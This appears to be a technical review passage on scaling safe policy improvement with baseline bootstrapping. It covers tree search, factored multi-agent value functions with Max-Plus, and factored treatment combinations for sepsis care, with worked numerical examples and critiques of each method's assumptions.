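The guarantee also requires very accurate predictions. Suppose episodes last 100 steps on average, D is 1.04, the compact states are discrete and the reward predictions are perfect. The average transition error must then be below about 0.0001 for ζ to be smaller than the largest possible difference between two policies.

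Deep SPI differs from SPIBB mainly in that it works online. After each update, the agent runs the new policy, collects fresh data and retrains the model, so many small steps can add up to a large change. Its guarantee covers one step away from the policy currently running, whereas SPIBB's covers the whole change from the baseline to the final policy, using only existing records. A steel plant that used Deep SPI would have to run every intermediate policy in production.

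In the maze, Deep SPI learned to distinguish the two corridor ends and scored about 8, while PPO, a standard online algorithm, merged them and scored about 4.8. Deep SPI also outperformed PPO overall on a standard set of Atari games, though training took almost four times as long. But the Atari agents learned from real game experience and used the world model's prediction errors only to guide their updates. When Delgrange and colleagues trained policies on trajectories imagined by the world model, which is closer to learning from a fixed log, the median score fell below PPO's. They also replaced the limit on each update with a penalty that is easier to compute, so the theorem does not strictly cover the tested algorithm.

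They do prove a version of the guarantee that uses a finite sample and a failure probability δ, as in safe policy improvement from logs. It requires independent samples of the situations the current policy encounters. A long log from the baseline might approximate these, but it could justify only the first small update, because the next one requires data from the updated policy. With the numbers above and δ = 0.05, even that first update would need about 1.8 billion samples to reduce the sampling error to the largest possible difference between two policies.

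## What can be done when there are too many joint actions to list?

A planner can avoid listing every joint action by searching only from states that actually occur and by building a joint action from its parts instead of comparing all the combinations. Researchers have used these two ideas to run baseline bootstrapping on simulated problems with up to 10⁴¹ states and 10¹⁶ joint actions. The safety guarantee then depends on extra assumptions, which some of the main tests did not satisfy.

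Suppose one controller directs ten warehouse robots, each with five possible actions. A joint action assigns one action to each robot, so there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, joint actions. Even a ten-year log with 5.3 million records would lack more than 4.4 million of them overall, and nearly all of them in any single state.

Counting records by component solves much of the data problem. If each of the ten robots has one yes-or-no variable that depends on three current variables and that robot's own action, the model has only 400 components. But Factored SPIBB still lists every state and every joint action when it plans. The ten variables give only 1,024 states, but pairing each state with every joint action gives about 10 billion state-action pairs, and the algorithm would have to compute a value for each.

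### Planning only for states that occur

Castellini, Bianchi and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement via Monte Carlo Tree Search*, dealt first with the number of states. When the process reaches a state, their algorithm, MCTS-SPIBB, uses the estimated model to run many simulations from that state, instead of computing a policy in advance. Monte Carlo tree search, the general technique, stores the results in a tree of visited states and runs more simulations of the actions that have done well so far.

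Ordinary tree search would try whichever action looked best, including actions with hardly any records. MCTS-SPIBB changes how each simulation picks an action:

1. Add up the baseline's probabilities for the bootstrapped actions in the current state.
2. With that total probability, draw one of the bootstrapped actions in the baseline's proportions.
3. Otherwise, pick the well-sampled action with the highest score, which is its average simulated return plus a bonus for having been tried seldom.

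The bonus is proportional to √(ln N / Nₐ), where N is the number of simulated visits to the state and Nₐ is the number of times the action was simulated there. After the simulations end, the best well-sampled action gets all the probability not assigned to the bootstrapped actions.

In the earlier four-action example, the baseline gave the bootstrapped actions 1 and 4 probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. One of those two actions would therefore be taken in 30% of the simulations, and the other 70% would be used to compare actions 2 and 3. With enough simulations, action 3 would prove better than action 2 and get a probability of 0.7, as in strict SPIBB.

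Castellini and colleagues prove that the result converges to the SPIBB policy as the number of simulations grows, so SPIBB's guarantee applies in the limit. A search that stops early still copies the baseline's probabilities for bootstrapped actions, but it may give the remaining probability to a well-sampled action that is worse than the baseline's mixture.

In practice, 10,000 simulations were enough to match SPIBB almost exactly on a 25-state grid and a ring of seven machines. Both methods equalled or beat the baseline on average and in the worst 15% of cases, but there were only 20 datasets of each size, so the worst 15% is three datasets.

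MCTS-SPIBB improved on the baseline in a problem with 35 machines, which has about 34 billion states. On the same computer, SPIBB stopped working beyond 10 machines, and a version that used dynamic programming stopped beyond 12. MCTS-SPIBB used 4,000 simulations and took about 12 seconds per decision, which would be acceptable for launching ladles but too slow for steering a car.

Data limited MCTS-SPIBB before computation did, because the method counts records for whole state-action pairs. With 5,000 trajectories, the share of well-sampled actions fell from 98% with 4 machines to 4% with 35. Four percent of 36 actions is between one and two, and strict SPIBB needs at least two well-sampled actions in a state before it can change the policy there.

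Bianchi, Castellini and colleagues (2025) added a second algorithm, SDP-SPIBB, in *Scaling Safe Policy Improvement*. It keeps dynamic programming but skips most of the computation. According to *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement for Single and Multi-Agent Systems*, by Bianchi, Castellini and Farinelli, it updates values only for pairs with non-zero estimated transition probabilities. With twenty yes-or-no variables and four actions, a full sweep would cover about 18 trillion combinations of state, action, next state and next action, far more than the transitions in a ten-year log. SDP-SPIBB's computation grows with the log instead, which could become a problem for a system that records data continuously.

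The shortcut saves much less with a factored model, because fewer of its transition probabilities are zero. Tree search suits factored models better because it only draws one next state at a time, and it can draw each variable separately.

Both algorithms still need a list of the actions. MCTS-SPIBB creates an entry for every action each time it adds a state to its tree. With 24 agents that have two actions each, that is 16.8 million entries per state.

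### Splitting the value of a joint action

*Scalable Safe Policy Improvement for Factored Multi-Agent MDPs* (Bianchi, Zorzi and colleagues, 2024) introduces FV-MCTS-SPIBB, an algorithm that combines tree search with a factored model and a factored value function. It assumes a central controller that sees the whole state and chooses every agent's action, and a baseline that did the same.

It counts records by local action, meaning the action of a single agent, which Factored SPIBB's dependency function already allowed. The threshold formula is also unchanged. For 32 machines with two variables each, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it requires at least 7.5 million records per component.

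The value function uses a coordination graph, which has a node for each agent and an edge between any two agents whose actions affect each other's results. The value of a joint action is a sum over nodes and edges:

Q(a) = Σ Qᵢ(aᵢ) + Σ Qᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)

If the ten robots stood in a ring and each had to coordinate only with its two neighbours, the sum would need 10 × 5 = 50 values for the robots and 10 × 25 = 250 for the pairs of neighbouring robots, for a total of 300 values per state instead of 9.8 million.

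To choose a joint action, the controller first draws one from the baseline. If any component of that joint action has too few records, the joint action is bootstrapped and the controller takes it. Otherwise, the controller discards it and searches for the best joint action made up entirely of well-sampled local actions. This gives the same probabilities as strict SPIBB without adding up the baseline's probabilities over millions of bootstrapped joint actions.

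### An example with three drones

Suppose three drones fly in a line, and each can hover, advance or land. The first must coordinate with the second, and the second with the third. The log has many records of each drone hovering and advancing, but only a few of each landing. Of the 27 joint actions, the 8 without a landing are well sampled and the other 19 are bootstrapped.

In the current state, the baseline keeps all three drones hovering with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1, it lands the first drone while the others hover. The controller draws one of these two options. If it draws the landing, it lands the first drone, regardless of how good or bad landing looks in the few available records. If it draws the triple hover, it searches.

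Suppose hovering is worth 0 for each drone, while advancing is worth 3 for the first and third and 4 for the second. Each pair of neighbouring drones that both advance risks a collision, which subtracts 5 from the total. If we chose each drone's action by its own value alone, all three would advance, for a total of 10 − 5 − 5 = 0.

The Max-Plus method finds a better combination by passing messages along the edges. Each drone tells its neighbour how well it could do for each of the neighbour's possible actions. The first drone can earn 3 if the second hovers, and 0 if the second advances, because hovering is then better than risking a collision. The third drone sends the same message. The second drone compares:

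| Second drone | Own value | From the first | From the third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hover | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Advance | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

It therefore hovers, and the other two advance. The new policy takes this joint action with probability 0.9 and the baseline's landing action with probability 0.1. This joint action may never appear in the log for this state.

The alternative, Variable Elimination, removes one agent at a time, replacing it with a table of its best replies to its neighbours' actions. It solves the smaller problem, then works backwards to recover each agent's action. On a line of drones, the two methods do the same arithmetic.

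In this example, each component depends on only one drone's action, so each drone can check its own actions separately. Bianchi and colleagues illustrate the method with such a case, but their formal definition is stricter. It allows a local action only if every joint action containing it is well sampled. Taken literally, this definition would rule out every action of all the other agents if one agent had a single rarely tried action.

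A search over local actions can fail when a component depends on two agents' actions. Suppose two drones meet at a crossing, and the baseline nearly always sends both left or both right. The logged data then has many samples of these two joint actions but few of left-right or right-left. Left is safe for one drone only if the other also goes left, and the same is true of right, so no local action is safe in every combination. The search therefore has no actions available, although strict SPIBB could still choose between the two well-sampled joint actions.

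### What the convergence result assumes

Bianchi and colleagues show that FV-MCTS-SPIBB converges to the best policy that SPIBB's restriction allows, with the usual formula for ζ. The result needs unlimited simulations and also depends on three further conditions:

- The true value of a joint action must split into the terms of the coordination graph.
- The action search must find the best combination. Max-Plus is certain to do so only if the graph has no cycles, while Variable Elimination works on any graph.
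- The search's exploration bonus must also split into separate parts for each agent. Bianchi and colleagues describe this as an open problem that has empirical support but no proof.

If the value doesn't split properly, the controller can choose a harmful joint action even with perfect data. In the published algorithm, each agent's term is the average of its own returns, and each edge's term is the average sum of its two agents' returns. Suppose one machine in a ring has an action that raises its own return by 1 and lowers each neighbour's by 1, so the team's return falls by 1. The machine's own term rises by 1, and its two edge terms don't change, because each adds the machine's gain to one neighbour's loss. The total therefore rises by 1, and the controller takes the action no matter how many simulations it runs.

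Cycles cause a different kind of error, because a message can travel around a cycle and return to the agent that sent it. That agent may then count its own payoffs again as if they came from other agents. Max-Plus often works well on graphs with cycles, but without a guarantee.

Variable Elimination avoids listing every joint action, but its running time can still grow exponentially, because removing an agent with many neighbours creates a table over all combinations of their actions. In the experiments it became too slow on a ring of 16 machines, which Bianchi and colleagues attribute to this exponential growth. That explanation doesn't fit a ring, where removing an agent only ever creates a table over two neighbours, so the implementation seems a likelier cause.

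The result also inherits the gap in Factored SPIBB's proof, which concerns policies that reach states the baseline never visited. The gap matters more here because the baseline took almost none of the joint actions in the current state.

### Results with machines and drones

The first test problem was a version of SysAdmin with one agent per machine. Each machine has a status (good, faulty or dead) and a load (idle, loaded or success), and its agent either activates it or does nothing. With n machines there are 9ⁿ states and 2ⁿ joint actions, so 32 machines give about 10³⁰ states and 4 billion joint actions. Ordinary SPIBB could handle only three machines, and at that size all the methods performed about equally well.

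On a ring of eight machines, FV-MCTS-SPIBB with Max-Plus had an average return of 22.3, compared with 13.4 for MCTS-SPIBB and about 12 for the baseline. It used 100 simulations per decision, while MCTS-SPIBB used 1,000. In a later comparison, Bianchi, Castellini and Farinelli gave MCTS-SPIBB 10,000 simulations, but its return was still only about 15, similar to that of SDP-SPIBB, so a lack of simulations doesn't seem to explain the difference. Bianchi and colleagues credit the more efficient use of data, but the methods also represent values differently, and the tests don't separate the two effects. With 24 and 32 machines, only the Max-Plus version improved on the baseline.

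To test the safeguards, they compared FV-MCTS-SPIBB with the same search without bootstrapping. These are the average returns for 16 machines in a star, where every machine connects only to a central one:

| Trajectories in the log | Baseline | Without bootstrapping | With bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21.2 | 19.2 | 21.5 |
| 100 | 21.2 | 21.7 | 23.0 |
| 10,000 | 21.2 | 38.9 | 37.1 |

These results resemble the earlier ones for Taxi and SysAdmin. A star has no cycles, so Max-Plus finds the best joint action. The ring has a cycle, so Max-Plus isn't guaranteed to find it, but the results were similar. With five trajectories and eight machines, the return was 13.1 with bootstrapping and 10.9 without.

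In the second problem, drone delivery, each drone has ten actions and must reach and board its target region without colliding with others. Boarding earns 1,000 points. With 16 drones there are 10¹⁶ joint actions and about 10⁴¹ states. The coordination graph changes as the drones move and often has cycles. FV-MCTS-SPIBB raised the average return from 457.7 to 655.6 with 8 drones, and from 454.2 to 748.1 with 16. No other safe policy improvement method could run at either size.

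The evidence for safety is weaker in this problem. With 8 drones and 50 trajectories, FV-MCTS-SPIBB scored 412.1. Bianchi and colleagues call this similar to the baseline, but the baseline averaged 457.7 in the other test with 8 drones. Without bootstrapping, the score was 372.1, and it remained below the baseline even with 5,000 trajectories.

For each log size in SysAdmin, the paper reports the average of the worst 15% of 100 runs, but it does not state whether each run used a new log. If the 100 runs shared one log, this average measures bad luck while the policy was running, not the risk of a misleading log.

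### When other agents choose for themselves

A central controller isn't always available, for example when a robot has to join a team it has never worked with. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this case. The method takes a log, a set of candidate policies for the robot and a specification of how its teammates might behave. It returns a candidate that performs well and gives statistical guarantees about user-defined undesirable behaviours. Choosing from finished candidates avoids searching over joint actions, but the result can be no better than the best candidate.

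*Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) applies bootstrapping to games in which each player repeatedly looks for a better reply to the others. Each player keeps its current strategy where the shared data are sparse and optimises elsewhere. The paper describes this as guaranteeing performance no worse than the baseline, a stronger claim than SPIBB's theorem. Each player optimises against the others' current strategies, so the comparison with the baseline may no longer hold once those strategies change.

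### Combinations of medical treatments

A doctor who chooses several treatments at once faces the same multiplication of options. Tang, Makar and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, write the value of a combination as a sum over its parts:

Q(s, a) = Σ q_d(s, a_d)

Here a_d is the choice for treatment d, and each term can depend on the patient's whole state. Ten treatments with five doses each need 50 terms per state instead of 9.8 million values. The formula resembles a coordination graph with no edges, but the method doesn't use a transition model or require the state to consist of separate variables.

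Tang and colleagues prove that the sum is exact if there is a summary of the patient's state for each treatment and three conditions hold:

- Each summary's next value depends only on its current value and its own treatment.
- The reward is a sum of parts, each depending on one summary and one treatment.
- The policy chooses each treatment independently, using only that treatment's summary.

The summaries have to exist, but nobody has to know what they are. The three conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Tang and colleagues give an example that violates all of them and still splits exactly.

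The third condition is easy to overlook. Suppose two unrelated tasks each give 1 point on completion, and γ = 0.9. A policy does nothing while both are unfinished, but once one is done it completes the other at the next step. Completing neither task now is worth 0, completing one is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and completing both is worth 2. The closest approximation by a sum of one term per task gives 0.45, 1.45 and 2.45. The error comes entirely from the policy, because the tasks don't affect each other.

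### When treatments interact

Suppose two drugs are each worth 1 on their own, and together they are worth 2 + β, where β measures their interaction. If the data cover the four options equally, the best-fitting sum is too low by β/4 for no treatment and for both drugs, and too high by β/4 for each drug alone:

| Treatment | True value, β = 1 | Estimate | True value, β = −1.5 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
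| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.375 |
| One drug | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Both drugs | 3 | 2.75 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

When the drugs reinforce each other, the method makes the right choice even though its estimates are wrong. In this example, the choice is correct for any β of at least −1. With β = −1.5, the method recommends both drugs, although either one alone would be better.

The danger is greater if the log has no record of the two drugs being given together. The sum then fits the other three options perfectly and predicts a value of 2 for the combination, whatever β is. If β = −3, the combination's true value is −1, and the method recommends the most harmful option.

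Tang and colleagues warn of this risk and consider the method unsuitable for drugs that counteract each other. They argue that doctors often combine drugs because the drugs work in different ways, and that many harmful interactions are known. When two drugs are known to interact, one can add a separate term for that pair to the sum, much like an edge in a coordination graph.

They also bound the loss relative to the best possible policy. If the true transitions differ by at most ε_p from a process that meets the conditions, and the rewards by at most ε_r, the loss is at most

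2ε_r/(1−γ) + γε_pRmax/(1−γ)²

With γ = 0.99, a transition difference of only 0.01 gives a bound of 99Rmax, almost as large as the maximum possible value of 100Rmax. The bound covers only the error from splitting the value, not the error from limited data. It also doesn't limit the loss relative to current practice, so the method doesn't meet the criterion for safe policy improvement.

### Results for sepsis

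Tang and colleagues first used a simulator of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation could each be given or withheld, which makes eight combinations. The simulator doesn't fully meet the conditions, because antibiotics and vasopressors both affect blood pressure.

When treatment was random and the data covered fewer than 5,000 simulated patients, the sum gave better policies than separate values for each combination. With more data, the separate values eventually did better, because their errors kept shrinking while the sum's error from leaving out the interaction remained. The sum had its clearest advantage when the log never contained the best combination. These comparisons use the median of ten runs, which shows little about the worst cases. For both methods, Tang and colleagues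 used the simulator to decide when to stop training.

They then used the records of 19,287 intensive-care patients, with five dose levels each of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. Here they added BCQ, an existing method that excludes actions the doctors rarely took in similar situations. The policy learned with a separate value for each of the 25 dose combinations almost never recommended more than 500 ml of fluid. The policy learned by summing one value for fluids and one for vasopressors did so more often, as the doctors had and as guidelines advise for very ill patients.

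The new policy's estimated value was 91.6, with a standard error of 2.1, on a scale where 100 would mean that every patient survived for 48 hours. The doctors' value was 90.3, so the data don't show that the new policy was better. The estimate comes from reweighting the records of 2,894 test patients, and it is only as precise as an estimate from about 178 patients would be without reweighting.

### Later work on combined actions

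*An Investigation of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Factorisable Action Spaces* (2024) tested several offline methods that split an action's value across its sub-actions. Nearly all did better than imitating the log. The paper lists interactions between sub-actions as a limitation that needs more research.

*Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) uses the sum for 1,870 combinations of ventilator settings but allows only combinations that occur in the data. This rules out combinations like the two drugs that nobody had ever given together, but it also means the sum can no longer be used to recommend an untried combination. The protection is limited because a combination can be allowed based on records of patients in a very different condition, whereas SPIBB requires enough records of it in the same state.

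*Improving and Accelerating Offline RL in Large Discrete Action Spaces* (2026) likewise argues that reliable offline learning must restrict policies to actions that the data support. FV-MCTS-SPIBB applies that restriction to each component, so it can still choose a new combination if every part of it has enough records.
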